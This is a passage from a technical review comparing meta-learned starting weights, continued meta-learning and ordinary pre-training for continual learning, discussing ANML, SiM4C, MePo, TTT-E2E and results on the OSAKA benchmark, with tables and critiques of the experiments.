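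In the stream, ANML freezes everything except the last layer of the prediction network. Beaulieu and colleagues presented 600 new characters in sequence, with 15 images each, for a total of 9,000 updates. The network received no further images of the first character during the last 8,985 of them. They then tested it on five unseen images of every character:

| Method | Layers that learn in the stream | Final accuracy, % | Relative loss compared with shuffled order, % |
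|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | last | 63.8 | 10 |
| OML, variant | last | 44.2 | 27 |
| OML | last two | 18.2 | 70 |
| Ordinary pre-training | last two | under 3, even on the images it had learned from | 99 |
| No pre-training | all | under 3, even on the images it had learned from | 99 |

Random guessing would score 0.17%. ANML reached 71% when the same images came in shuffled order, so learning them in sequence lowered its accuracy by only about seven percentage points. These results are strong evidence that rehearsal can prevent most forgetting over a long stream, and that 20-update rehearsals can prepare a network for thousands of updates.

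The baselines are less convincing. After 20 passes through shuffled images, the network with ordinary pre-training reached 48.7% accuracy, while the one with no pre-training reached 61.8%. Since this pre-training did worse than none, it is a poor example of what ordinary pre-training can do. The gap between ANML and OML is also weak evidence about the effect of the neuromodulatory network, since later work traced much of ANML's gain to resetting the output weights in the first step.

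Beaulieu and colleagues used 963 Omniglot characters for pre-training and drew the stream of 600 new characters from the remaining 660. The result therefore concerns new classes in the same domain, the mildest kind of task shift, in a much longer sequence than in pre-training. It provides no evidence about a stream of photographs or a new labelling rule. In the OSAKA experiments, which did add other datasets to the stream, models that kept updating their starting weights did better than models with a fixed body.

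### Overfitting to the pre-training classes

Longer pre-training eventually made ANML worse at learning new characters in sequence, even though they came from the same dataset. In *A Simple Recipe to Meta-Learn Forward and Backward Transfer*, Cetin, Carta and Celiktutan (2023) saved ANML's weights at regular points during pre-training and trained each saved version on a stream of 600 new characters. Final accuracy began to fall after about 20,000 outer-loop steps of pre-training. When the streams were built from the pre-training characters instead, accuracy kept rising for as long as pre-training went on. Cetin and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network fits its training examples too closely, whereas here the ability to learn without forgetting had become too specific to the training classes.

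The published version of ANML was trained for 20,000 outer-loop steps, stopping about where the decline began, so its 63.8% is probably close to its peak. Someone deploying the robot would have to decide when to stop training without access to the later tasks.

Their alternative, SiM4C, shortens the inner loop to a single step on one image of a character. The outer loop is a harder test, measuring the loss on all 20 images of that character, including 19 the inner loop did not use, together with a remember set. Taking only one inner step makes it practical to compute the exact outer gradient, whereas the published code for OML and ANML uses the first-order approximation. After 600 new characters, Cetin and colleagues measured accuracy of over 71% for SiM4C, 62% for ANML and 56% for an improved later version of OML. SiM4C has no neuromodulatory network and trained about four times as fast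 as ANML. Its accuracy on new characters rose, then levelled off without declining.

Gradients show the overfitting more directly. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the loss on examples A and B, a gradient step of small size α on A changes the loss on B by about −α⟨g_A, g_B⟩. Learning A therefore lowers the loss on B when the gradients point in similar directions and raises it when they point in opposite directions. Cetin and colleagues recorded how well gradients aligned during the stream, both between images of the same character and between each new image and a test batch covering all the characters. ANML's gradients aligned about as well as SiM4C's on the pre-training characters, but less well on new ones. This suggests that ANML's pre-training produced weights for which updates rarely conflict on the pre-training characters, and that this property carried over only partly to other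 characters.

The overfitting is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Cetin and colleagues attribute SiM4C's advantage to its emphasis on unseen images and its exact gradient, but their ablations only partly support this. SiM4C's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points without the additional unseen images, perhaps because the remember set already contains many images that the inner loop has not used. It fell by about two points with the first-order gradient and by about three with 20 inner steps. No single change brought SiM4C down to ANML's level, so some of the gap must come from a combination of these changes or from other differences between the networks.

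SiM4C doesn't answer the question about unlike tasks either, because Cetin and colleagues assume that the pre-training tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks expected in the stream. If ANML's protection against forgetting weakens between one set of handwritten characters and another, it could weaken much more between tasks involving factory parts and tasks involving laundry, but the experiment with handwritten characters doesn't measure how much more.

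### Rehearsal with other image datasets in the stream

A recent version of the idea does use different datasets for rehearsal and for the stream. *MePo* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from large image networks pre-trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-21K and adds a period of rehearsal, using artificial task sequences cut from the pre-training data. In the inner loop, the whole network learns the tasks of one sequence in order. It is then trained for one step on held-out images from all of those tasks together, which corrects some of the bias towards the latest task. Finally, a Reptile-style update changes the body of the network without computing a gradient through the sequence.

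The streams came from CIFAR-100 (small photographs of everyday objects), ImageNet-R (artistic and other unusual renderings of ImageNet classes) and CUB-200 (bird species). The network received each example once, and the same class could appear in several tasks. With one of their pre-trained networks, Sun and colleagues report that adding MePo to an existing continual learning method produced gains of 15.10% on CIFAR-100, 13.36% on ImageNet-R and 12.56% on CUB-200.

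These kinds of input are new relative to the rehearsed sequences, so the result is better evidence of transfer than Omniglot can provide. But MePo has a second component, which uses statistics from the pre-training data to balance the output layer between classes, and the headline gains reflect both components. ImageNet-21K is also so broad that it probably covered many of the objects and birds in the streams. The experiment supports rehearsal on top of broad ordinary pre-training, but it doesn't show that MAML or ANIL alone would have the same effect.

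### TTT-E2E

The most ambitious modern case for this view concerns language models. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Transformers, the standard architecture, use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. Full attention uses all of them for every prediction, which takes much more computation as the text gets longer. Sliding-window attention uses only the most recent ones, so the model loses direct access to the rest.

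*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) treats a long text as a continual learning problem. Its method, TTT-E2E, uses a sliding window of about 8,000 tokens and keeps training the model as it reads. After roughly every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on its prediction errors for those tokens, so information that has left the window can survive in the weights. Some earlier methods also trained language models as they read, but started from ordinary pre-trained weights.

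TTT-E2E meta-learns the starting weights W₀ for this purpose. In its simplest form, with one update per token, let ℓₜ(W) be the loss on token t with weights W, and let Wₜ₋₁ be the weights after the model has trained on the earlier tokens. For a text of T tokens, the outer loop minimises

(1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Without meta-learning, pre-training minimises

(1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(W₀)

The first objective trains weights to predict well while they are changing, whereas the second trains weights to predict well if they never change. The first objective's gradient therefore has to pass through the updates, as in MAML. MAML's inner loop learns from a support set, but TTT-E2E's learns from a single text, and the model predicts each token before training on it.

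TTT-E2E's objective resembles cumulative accuracy, because it scores each prediction before the model learns from the answer. It therefore penalises forgetting only when the forgotten information would have helped predict later text, whereas OML's outer loop goes back and tests the model on the whole sequence.

Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change while the model reads. Tandon and colleagues froze the attention layers because updating them in the inner loop made pre-training unstable. They also added a fixed layer next to each changing one to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

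Tandon and colleagues isolated the effect of meta-learning in a toy experiment. They removed attention from a small Transformer, so that it could use only the current token to predict the next one, and then let it train on texts of 128 tokens. The model came close to a Transformer with full attention when it started from meta-learned weights, although the same training barely helped when it started from ordinary ones. This is the clearest evidence for meta-learning in their work, but none of the six baselines for their larger models starts from ordinary weights and trains as it reads.

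With 760 million parameters and texts of about 8,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a loss of 2.805, compared with 2.827 for sliding-window attention. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) fell from 16.9 to 16.5. The modified architecture had a loss of 2.825 without training on the text, so nearly all of the gain comes from training the model on the text as it reads, starting from weights prepared for this. The gain is small but far above the 0.001 that Tandon and colleagues treat as noise.

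The case is stronger for long texts. With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E kept a steady advantage over full attention from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Sliding-window attention alone fell behind as the texts grew, and so did Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two alternatives to full attention. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E also processed the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. However, pre-training it on texts of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as pre-training with full attention.

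TTT-E2E was already ahead within the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update, so part of this advantage doesn't come from learning from the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights need to suit only the next batch of tokens, because later updates will adapt them to the rest, while fixed weights have to suit the entire text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes that the gap between TTT-E2E and its Transformer baseline stays roughly constant as more text accumulates, and suggests that its fixed update rule, which resembles MAML's, may limit how well it learns from few examples. But unlike sliding-window attention, TTT-E2E didn't fall behind on long texts, so its updates must preserve something useful.

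TTT-E2E doesn't preserve exact details. In one test, the model had to retrieve a passkey hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time, TTT-E2E 6% and sliding-window attention 7%. Once the passkey had left the window, training on it didn't help the model recall it. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant. This would be a serious failure for a robot that must remember which shirt belongs to whom.

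### Tests on unfamiliar text

Tandon and colleagues did not test TTT-E2E on text unlike its training text. They pre-trained it on filtered web pages, fine-tuned it on books to handle longer texts, and measured the loss on held-out parts of both collections. A new book is a new task from a familiar source, much like a new Omniglot character. The passkey test uses artificial text, but it is meant to measure recall. Nobody appears to have since published a comparison of starting weights with and without meta-learning when each is trained on an unfamiliar kind of text, such as a new language or an unusual technical notation.

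The 2026 follow-ups change other things:

- *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tests much longer texts. Its own method, E²-TTT, still finds over 90% of passkeys at eight times the length used in training.
- *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains on long documents and tests on artificial retrieval tasks and questions about real documents. This changes what the model has to do, but it doesn't compare familiar with unfamiliar text.
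- *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) changes the rehearsal. The inner loop takes one gradient step on a document, and the outer loop tests whether the model can then answer questions without seeing the document. The system stores these gradients separately and retrieves the relevant ones later, which avoids cumulative changes to the weights.

It is also unclear how much of TTT-E2E's learning would last. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) examined 24 papers on related methods and classed TTT-E2E's results as evidence of adaptation to the current text, the lowest of its three levels. The next page of a book shares its topic, names and vocabulary with the last one, so a model can predict it better without learning a fact it could use elsewhere. In the paper's own experiment, one gradient step on an invented fact made the correct answer more probable in language models of three sizes,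 but none of them could produce the fact when asked. Those models had no meta-learned starting weights, so TTT-E2E might not fail the same test, but the result shows that a lower loss is not enough to establish that a model will remember.

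## The view that the starting weights must keep learning after deployment

Designers can meta-train a model only on the tasks they have, so some researchers expect any fixed set of starting weights to meet tasks it does not suit. They want the outer loop to keep running after deployment. The robot would still leave the factory with meta-learned weights, but those weights would keep changing as it met new kinds of task in the home. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) states the principle: "Stability should not be confused with immutability." Weights that never change keep every old ability without adding new ones.

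*Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* tests this view by comparing fixed starting weights with weights that keep learning. Caccia and colleagues pre-trained networks, then tested them on streams that mixed familiar tasks with out-of-distribution ones.

### The OSAKA benchmark

An OSAKA stream usually has 10,000 steps. At each step:

1. The current task continues with probability α. Otherwise the program switches to another task, without telling the model.
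2. The model predicts the labels of a new batch of examples from the current task.
3. The program records the accuracy and reveals the labels, and the model may learn from them.

A task lasts 1/(1 − α) steps on average, which is 50 steps when α is 0.98 and 10 steps when α is 0.90, so the stream has about 200 task changes in the slow setting and about 1,000 in the fast one. Tasks can return, and the score is cumulative accuracy.

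Caccia and colleagues built three versions of the benchmark:

- Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST: pre-training uses 1,000 Omniglot characters. The stream adds handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). Each task has ten classes, with one example of each per batch.
- Synbols: pre-training teaches the network to tell apart characters from several alphabets, printed on random backgrounds. The stream adds a new alphabet and a different question about the old ones, namely which font a character is in. Each task has four classes, with four examples of each per batch.
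- Tiered-ImageNet: pre-training uses photographs from 20 broad categories. The stream adds six more categories that resemble the first 20 and eight that differ more. This stream has 20,000 steps.

In the first two versions, half of the tasks come from the pre-training distribution and a quarter come from each new source. In Tiered-ImageNet, half of them come from the eight distant categories. Font recognition most resembles sorting laundry by owner, because the images stay the same and the labelling rule changes.

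*Expanding continual few-shot learning benchmarks to include recognition of specific instances* (2022) notes that most methods do badly under these conditions. They might do even worse in a real home, because nobody could tune a household robot on tasks it has yet to meet. Caccia and colleagues chose step sizes and other settings using streams with the same mix of old and new tasks as the final test, then ran each method on 20 fresh streams.

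### Font recognition with fixed starting weights

The Synbols results contain the best evidence against fixed starting weights. The table gives cumulative accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 25:

| Method | Old alphabets, α = 0.98 | New alphabet, α = 0.98 | Fonts, α = 0.98 | Old alphabets, α = 0.90 | New alphabet, α = 0.90 | Fonts, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 90.3 | 65.7 | 37.9 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 40.4 |
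| ANIL | 91.3 | 59.0 | 33.2 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 35.1 |
| Online Adam, no pre-training | 63.7 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 28.3 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

Online Adam starts from random weights and trains a single network throughout the stream with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. When tasks lasted 50 steps, it outperformed MAML by about 13 points and ANIL by more than 17 on fonts. On the old alphabets, it trailed both by more than 26 points. On the new alphabet, it was level with ANIL and about six points behind MAML.

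Pre-training probably hurt font recognition because ignoring the font helps a network recognise letters in any font. The body therefore learns not to pass on font information, as with any input that no pre-training task needs. MAML can update its body in the inner loop, but it scored only 4.7 points higher than ANIL, so a few updates did little to recover the missing information.

The amount of data also matters. MAML and ANIL return to the same starting weights after every batch, so each prediction draws on the 16 labelled images in the previous batch. Online Adam never restarts, so over 50 steps it learns from about 800 images of the same task, and its body keeps improving from one font task to the next. Because the methods differ in both pre-training and restarts, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

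### Why the rate of change matters

When tasks lasted only 10 steps, the order on fonts reversed. MAML scored 40.4%, ANIL 35.1% and Online Adam 26.9%, barely above chance.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a slow learner climbs steadily from 25% to 70% over its first 20 steps on a task, then stays there. A learner that restarts at each step scores 25% on the first step, because its weights still fit the previous task, and 38% on every later step. If tasks last 50 steps, the slow learner averages 61% and the restarting one 38%. If they last 10 steps, the slow learner averages 35%, because each task ends before it reaches its higher scores, and the restarting one averages 37%.

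Online Adam's performance fell further than this example would suggest, and it fell on the old alphabets too. Online Adam has only one set of weights, so it must unlearn the previous task's labels each time the task changes. Because the task changed every 10 steps, it may never have had time to learn useful features.

If a method restarts at each task change, more frequent changes should lower its accuracy only by adding more first steps. MAML's results on the old alphabets roughly fit this. It scored 90.3% at α = 0.98. If it guesses at random on the first step of each task and is equally accurate on all later steps, it should score about 85% at α = 0.90. It scored 86.3%.

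ANIL's accuracy on the new alphabet rose from 59.0% to 68.7% when tasks changed faster, which is unexpected because faster changes cannot help a method that starts afresh each time. The most likely explanation is that the search picked different settings for the two rates of task change. The spread between runs was below two points, so settings can evidently affect accuracy more than chance differences between streams do. Gaps of a few points between methods therefore deserve caution.

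### Tiered-ImageNet

The shift to unfamiliar photographs did much less damage. These are again cumulative accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Familiar, α = 0.98 | Distant, α = 0.98 | Total, α = 0.98 | Familiar, α = 0.90 | Distant, α = 0.90 | Total, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.4 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| ANIL | 65.7 | 59.5 | 62.4 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| Online Adam, no pre-training | 43.9 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
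| Continual-MAML, full version | 68.7 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 53.4 |

On Tiered-ImageNet, MAML and ANIL scored four to six points lower on the distant categories than on the familiar ones. On Synbols, they scored more than 45 points lower on fonts than on old alphabets, at either rate of change. The Tiered-ImageNet gap is small even though the familiar tasks use the same classes that the networks saw in pre-training. Features that separate one set of photographed objects evidently provide much of what is needed to separate another.

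At α = 0.90, fixed MAML had the best total of any method. The version of Continual-MAML that came closest, which does not detect task changes, reached 59.7%. Caccia and colleagues attribute this to the risk of misjudging when a task has changed, which can lead a method that keeps learning to mix gradients from two tasks. When the new tasks are not far from the old ones, the harm from this mixing outweighs the benefit of continued learning.

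The caption of the published table mistakenly describes α = 0.98 as the more non-stationary setting, as does the appendix. In the text, a higher α means that tasks last longer. A reader who relied on the caption would conclude that fixed starting weights win when tasks change slowly, but they won when tasks changed quickly.

### How Continual-MAML works

Caccia and colleagues call Continual-MAML's starting weights θ slow weights and its fitted weights θ′ fast weights. During pre-training, the network also learns the size of its inner step. Each new batch in the stream then sets off the following procedure:

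1. The model predicts with θ′, receives the labels and computes its loss.
2. The program takes one inner step from θ on the same batch. This produces trial weights, and the program computes their loss on the batch too.
3. If the loss of θ′ exceeds the trial loss by less than a threshold γ, the program assumes that the task has not changed. It takes another inner step from θ′ and stores the batch.
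4. If the difference is γ or more, the program assumes that a new task has begun. It fits weights from θ to some of the stored data and measures their loss on other stored data, as in an outer loop. It then updates θ with a step that grows with this loss, empties the store, and fits a new θ′ to the latest batch.

Suppose the threshold γ is 1. In the middle of a task, θ′ might have a loss of 0.5 on a new batch and the trial weights 0.3. The difference of 0.2 is below γ, so the program continues without an update. After a change of task, θ′ often assigns high probability to wrong answers. Its loss might be 3.0 and the trial weights' loss 0.6, and the difference of 2.4 triggers an update. The threshold needs some margin because the program scores the trial weights on the same batch it just trained them on. With a well-chosen γ, the method detected nearly all task changes on Synbols and raised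 few false alarms.

The outer step size is η × g(loss), where η is the largest step allowed and g lies between 0 and 1. A second setting, λ, controls how quickly g rises. The main text and the appendix give opposite descriptions of λ's effect, so anyone who reimplements the method has to check which description the code follows.

Caccia and colleagues tested the two additions, scaling the updates by the loss and continuing to fit the current task, by adding them one after the other. The figures are total cumulative accuracy in per cent:

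| Version | Synbols, α = 0.98 | Synbols, α = 0.90 | Tiered-ImageNet, α = 0.98 | Tiered-ImageNet, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no pre-training | 74.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 53.7 |
| Basic, with pre-training | 78.4 | 73.3 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| + updates scaled by the loss | 74.8 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 59.7 |
| + continued fitting until a change | 86.3 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 53.4 |

Scaling the updates helped on Tiered-ImageNet but hurt on Synbols. Continued fitting brought the largest single gain, 11.5 points on Synbols with long tasks. On Tiered-ImageNet with short tasks, however, it lowered accuracy and made results erratic, with a spread of 6.4 points between runs.

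The large gain on Synbols was similar for all three kinds of task: 11.8 points on the old alphabets, 11.2 on the new one and 12.5 on fonts. The old alphabets needed no new features, so most of this gain probably came from learning each task from more examples. A fixed θ with the same continued fitting might have gained nearly as much. The study did not include this control, so the full method's 15-point lead over fixed MAML on Synbols overstates the value of updating the starting weights.

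### Separating the updates from the pre-training

The basic version gives a cleaner comparison. With pre-training, it differs from fixed MAML mainly in that it updates θ during the stream. Without pre-training, it shows what the same updates achieve from random weights. Subtracting the published accuracies gives the effect of each ingredient, in percentage points:

| Tasks in the stream | Effect of updating θ, α = 0.98 | Effect of updating θ, α = 0.90 | Effect of pre-training, α = 0.98 | Effect of pre-training, α = 0.90 |
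|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synbols, old alphabets | −3.7 | −4.3 | +7.2 | +15.5 |
| Synbols, new alphabet | +12.5 | +10.7 | +1.9 | +12.1 |
| Synbols, fonts | +23.0 | +13.4 | −0.7 | +4.5 |
| Tiered-ImageNet, familiar categories | −4.0 | −6.9 | −2.1 | +4.3 |
| Tiered-ImageNet, similar new categories | −2.6 | −4.9 | −2.8 | +4.7 |
| Tiered-ImageNet, distant categories | +2.8 | +0.6 | −2.3 | +3.7 |

Updating the starting weights greatly improved scores on fonts and the new alphabet. It lowered scores on the old alphabets by about four points, a kind of forgetting that slows the learning of old tasks. On Tiered-ImageNet, it raised scores only a little on the distant categories and lowered them by more on the others.

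Whether the updates help overall therefore depends on the mix of tasks. On Synbols with long tasks, they lose 3.7 points on old alphabets and gain 23.0 on fonts, so the gain offsets the loss once fonts make up about 14% of the stream. On Tiered-ImageNet with short tasks, the loss is 6.9 and the gain 0.6, so the tasks that gain would have to make up 92% of the stream. These figures are rough because the effects would themselves change with the mix; for example, a network that rarely saw fonts would learn less about them.

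The effects of pre-training are harder to reconcile with the usual case for MAML. When tasks lasted 50 steps, pre-training made almost no difference to font recognition and slightly lowered accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet. When they lasted 10 steps, it helped on every kind of task. A network that keeps meta-learning for thousands of steps can apparently make up for the lack of pre-training if each task provides enough data. The averages also cover the whole stream, and pre-training probably helped more near the beginning, when users would form their first impression of a household robot.

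On the Omniglot version, Caccia and colleagues found that pre-training did not improve Continual-MAML at all, so they ran their ablations without it:

| Method | Total, α = 0.98 | FashionMNIST, α = 0.98 | Total, α = 0.90 | FashionMNIST, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 84.5 | 63.5 | 75.5 | 56.2 |
| ANIL | 75.3 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 47.6 |
| Online Adam, no pre-training | 73.9 | 62.3 | 23.8 | 22.1 |
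| Continual-MAML, both additions, no pre-training | 92.8 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 71.1 |

Continual-MAML with no pre-training beat pre-trained MAML by about eight points at either rate. At α = 0.98, it was also half a point ahead on the Omniglot characters that MAML had trained for. These results are good evidence that continued learning works, but rather poor evidence that MAML pre-training is the reason.

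The study has no clear control with ordinary pre-training. Its fine-tuning baseline starts from pre-trained weights and continues training with Adam. This baseline scored 64.0% on Synbols at α = 0.98 and 26.6% at α = 0.90, close to Online Adam both times. It is unclear how the baseline was pre-trained, because one appendix table lists ANIL but the table of settings lists no inner loop.

### Are fixed representations "inapplicable"?

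Caccia and colleagues conclude that their results demonstrate the "inapplicability" of current meta-continual learning to real scenarios, because a fixed body will prevent a model from learning tasks outside the pre-training distribution. Their evidence is the font task with α = 0.98, where Continual-MAML leads MAML by 23.7 points and ANIL by 28.4. (Those figures come from the version of Continual-MAML without pre-training.)

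The font task shows that fixed starting weights can fail badly. If a family sorts laundry by a feature the factory trained the robot to ignore, a few labelled shirts will not be enough, and weights that keep learning do much better over time. But the claim that starting weights must keep learning after deployment goes well beyond this result.

Caccia and colleagues did not test OML, ANML or any other method that meta-trains on sequences, and ANIL is a weak stand-in for them because it restarts for each batch. OML might have used the 800 images of a font task where ANIL used 16. A frozen body that ignored fonts would still have limited OML, but nobody can tell from ANIL's score by how much.

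The effect also varied widely. On Tiered-ImageNet at α = 0.98, ANIL beat the basic version of Continual-MAML, with or without pre-training. On Synbols at α = 0.90, ANIL's total was 70.2%, nine points above Continual-MAML without pre-training and only six below the full method. A fixed body clearly can learn some tasks outside the pre-training distribution if they use similar features.

OSAKA also favors methods that update their starting weights. Old tasks return throughout the stream, and in two of the three versions they make up half of it, so the weights get constant practice on them. Caccia and colleagues compare this to replay and argue that deployed systems benefit from it too. That holds for a robot that handles mugs every day but less so for one that spends a month on laundry, and OSAKA contains no long stretch without familiar tasks. When asked whether θ would remain a good starting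 point if tasks never returned, they answered that it would, because the stream still trains it with MAML's loss. But that loss rewards fast learning only on the tasks now in the stream.

### Online meta-learning, MetaBGD and MOCA

Continual-MAML was not the first attempt to meta-learn during a stream. In 2019 Finn, Rajeswaran, Kakade and Levine proposed online meta-learning, in which tasks arrive one at a time and the model should learn each new one faster than the last. Their algorithm, FTML (follow the meta-leader), chooses the starting weights that would have worked best on all tasks so far:

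θ for the next task = the θ that minimises Σₛ L(θ′ₛ; Qₛ) over all earlier tasks s

where θ′ₛ stands for the weights fitted to task s from θ. Under suitable conditions, its regret after T tasks grows no faster than log T, so the average regret per task approaches zero.

This guarantee compares FTML with the best single θ in hindsight. When the tasks come from two distant groups, even the best single θ can be poor, as in the one-parameter example, where it more than tripled the loss. A learner that averages over the whole past also adapts slowly. Chen, Shui and colleagues, in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Continual Meta-Learning*, point out that its steps get smaller as tasks accumulate, so it hardly learns from a new environment that appears late. FTML also has to know where one task ends and the next begins, and it stores the data of every task. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in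 *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection*, explain that FTML's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the stream, while Continual-MAML's depends only on how long a task lasts, because it clears its stored data at each task change. In their tests, a different method that stores all past tasks ran out of memory after about 6,500 steps of Tiered-ImageNet.

MetaBGD, which He and colleagues proposed in 2019, drops the requirement for marked boundaries and tries to prevent forgetting. It combines MAML with Bayesian gradient descent, which stores two numbers for each weight, a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. The update is

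μ ← μ − βσ² × (average gradient)

where β is a step size and the average runs over weights sampled from around μ. If two weights have the same average gradient and one has a tenth of the other's uncertainty, it moves a hundredth as far. Weights that earlier tasks have pinned down therefore barely change.

On OSAKA, this protection usually lowered accuracy. Caccia and colleagues compared MetaBGD with the basic version of Continual-MAML, which lacks the protection. Neither method was pre-trained. Continual-MAML scored higher in five of the six settings and needed about a fifth of the computation. MetaBGD won only on the Omniglot version with long tasks, by 91.1% to 89.5%. Its worst result was on Tiered-ImageNet with short tasks, 46.8% against 53.7%. Remembering tasks that don't return does little to raise cumulative accuracy, so MetaBGD might have done relatively better on a test of final accuracy.

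MOCA (meta-learning via online changepoint analysis), from Harrison, Sharma, Finn and Pavone, focuses on detecting task changes. Continual-MAML uses a threshold to decide whether the task has changed, whereas MOCA keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change. A surprising batch makes a recent change more probable, and the model then gives less weight to what it learned before. The procedure is differentiable, so pre-training can improve the network and its use of these probabilities together. But MOCA was tested on streams that resembled the pre-training data, with all classes known in advance and a fixed labelling rule. The tests show that a model can cope without marked task boundaries, but not how it would cope with out-of-distribution tasks. OSAKA did not include MOCA.

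### Later tests on OSAKA's datasets

Other researchers have since reused OSAKA, mostly to improve on Continual-MAML. *Learning where to learn* (2021) meta-learns a switch for each weight that controls whether the inner loop can change it. On the Omniglot version, this raised Continual-MAML's accuracy from 92.8% to 94.2% at α = 0.98 and from 83.3% to 86.3% at α = 0.90. Letting the inner loop change fewer weights thus improved accuracy, and the gain was larger when tasks changed more often.

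The same work also examined which layers the frozen weights were in. In ordinary few-shot training on miniImageNet, meta-learning mostly froze the early layers, much as ANIL does by design. In a related online method, trained on streams of rotated handwritten digits, it froze the layers nearest the output most and the early layers less. That makes sense for rotated digits, because the images change while the labels keep their meaning. This result also suggests that choosing to freeze the body in advance may freeze the wrong part of the network for later tasks.

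Sow and colleagues reran all three versions with faster task changes, at α = 0.90 and 0.75. They let each model learn from a support set of the current task before scoring it on a query set. This removes the unavoidable failure on the first step, so their figures are not comparable with the original ones. Under this scoring, the rate of task change should not affect fixed MAML, and it had almost no effect. Accuracy on Omniglot was 95.1% at the slower rate and 95.5% at the faster one.

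Their method, LEEDS, treats familiar and unfamiliar tasks differently. It updates θ once at the start of a familiar task, and at every step of an unfamiliar one. To tell them apart, it computes a score from the network's raw outputs that tends to be lower for unusual inputs. It stores no past data. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for α = 0.90, where CMAML++ is their version of Continual-MAML with detection of task changes:

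| Method | Omniglot | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Synbols, new tasks | Tiered-ImageNet, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 95.1 | 62.0 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| ANIL | 96.5 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 34.5 | 57.6 |
| CMAML++ | 98.8 | 92.5 | 76.2 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| LEEDS | 99.4 | 96.4 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 67.4 |

As in the original study, weights that keep learning have a large advantage on digits, clothing and Synbols, and a small one on Tiered-ImageNet. When tasks changed faster still, at α = 0.75, fixed MAML again scored higher than CMAML++ overall on Tiered-ImageNet, with 62.5% to 61.3%. LEEDS still beat both with 64.5%, so a better rule for when to update can remove at least some of the disadvantage of continued learning.

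However, the score that LEEDS uses depends on the images and not on their labels, so it cannot distinguish a font task from a character task on the same images. In a home, the family's shirts would score as familiar whether the robot had to sort them by fabric or by owner. LEEDS would still detect the change of task from the jump in its loss, but it would update θ only once.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues took the rate of change to its limit and introduced a new task at every step. The source of the tasks, such as old alphabets or fonts, changed less often, with probability 0.2 per step on Synbols and 0.4 on the Omniglot version. Each model learned from a few examples before its test:

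| Method | Synbols, total | Synbols, fonts | Omniglot version, total | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 76.7 | 40.5 | 83.8 | 61.0 |
| Continual-MAML | 61.9 | 37.9 | 85.9 | 64.2 |
| DCML | 77.4 | 42.4 | 86.9 | 66.7 |

On Synbols, fixed MAML beat Continual-MAML by about 15 points overall and led even on fonts. Caccia and colleagues had designed Continual-MAML for tasks that last several steps, so it loses one of its main strengths on this stream. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to Continual-MAML's practice of scaling updates by the loss, which they think makes θ overfit when the tasks within one source vary widely.

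Their own method, DCML, takes a large outer step when the source of the tasks changes, then progressively smaller ones until the next change. This recovers the lost accuracy but adds little more. DCML beats fixed MAML by 0.7 points on Synbols and 1.9 on fonts. Continued learning seemed essential for font recognition when a task lasted 50 steps, but it makes little difference here.

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound that shows why the length of stay matters. For convex losses, with N periods of M tasks each, the average excess error of DCML is at most on the order of

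(V̄ + 1/√M + √P/(M√N)) × √(1/K + 1/m)

where V̄ is the typical distance from a period's best starting point to its tasks' solutions, P reflects how far the best starting point moves in total, K is the number of inner steps and m the number of examples per task. A single fixed starting point would have the larger distance V for the whole stream in place of V̄. If V̄ is 1, V is 1.8 and the best starting point moves three units per period, the two other terms in the first bracket add about 0.12 when a period lasts 100 tasks and 0.93 when it lasts four. Moving the starting point saves 0.8, so on these figures, which ignore constants, it pays in the first case and not in the second.

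Researchers have also taken an interest in such methods for vehicles and robots. *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach* (2024) discusses FTML and Continual-MAML as ways to keep a model of a vehicle's motion up to date. *Efficient Continual Adaptation of Pretrained Robotic Policy with Online Meta-Learned Adapters* (2025) applies online meta-learning to simulated robot tasks, adding small trainable modules to a pre-trained controller and meta-learning them from the data of earlier tasks. When one experiment replaced the pre-training tasks with five from another collection, which differed more from the tasks that followed, performance fell by 14.6%, even though the modules continued to meta-learn. Updating after deployment made this robot less dependent on its starting weights, but how well it learned still depended on the tasks it had practised before.

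## The view that ordinary pre-training does as well or better

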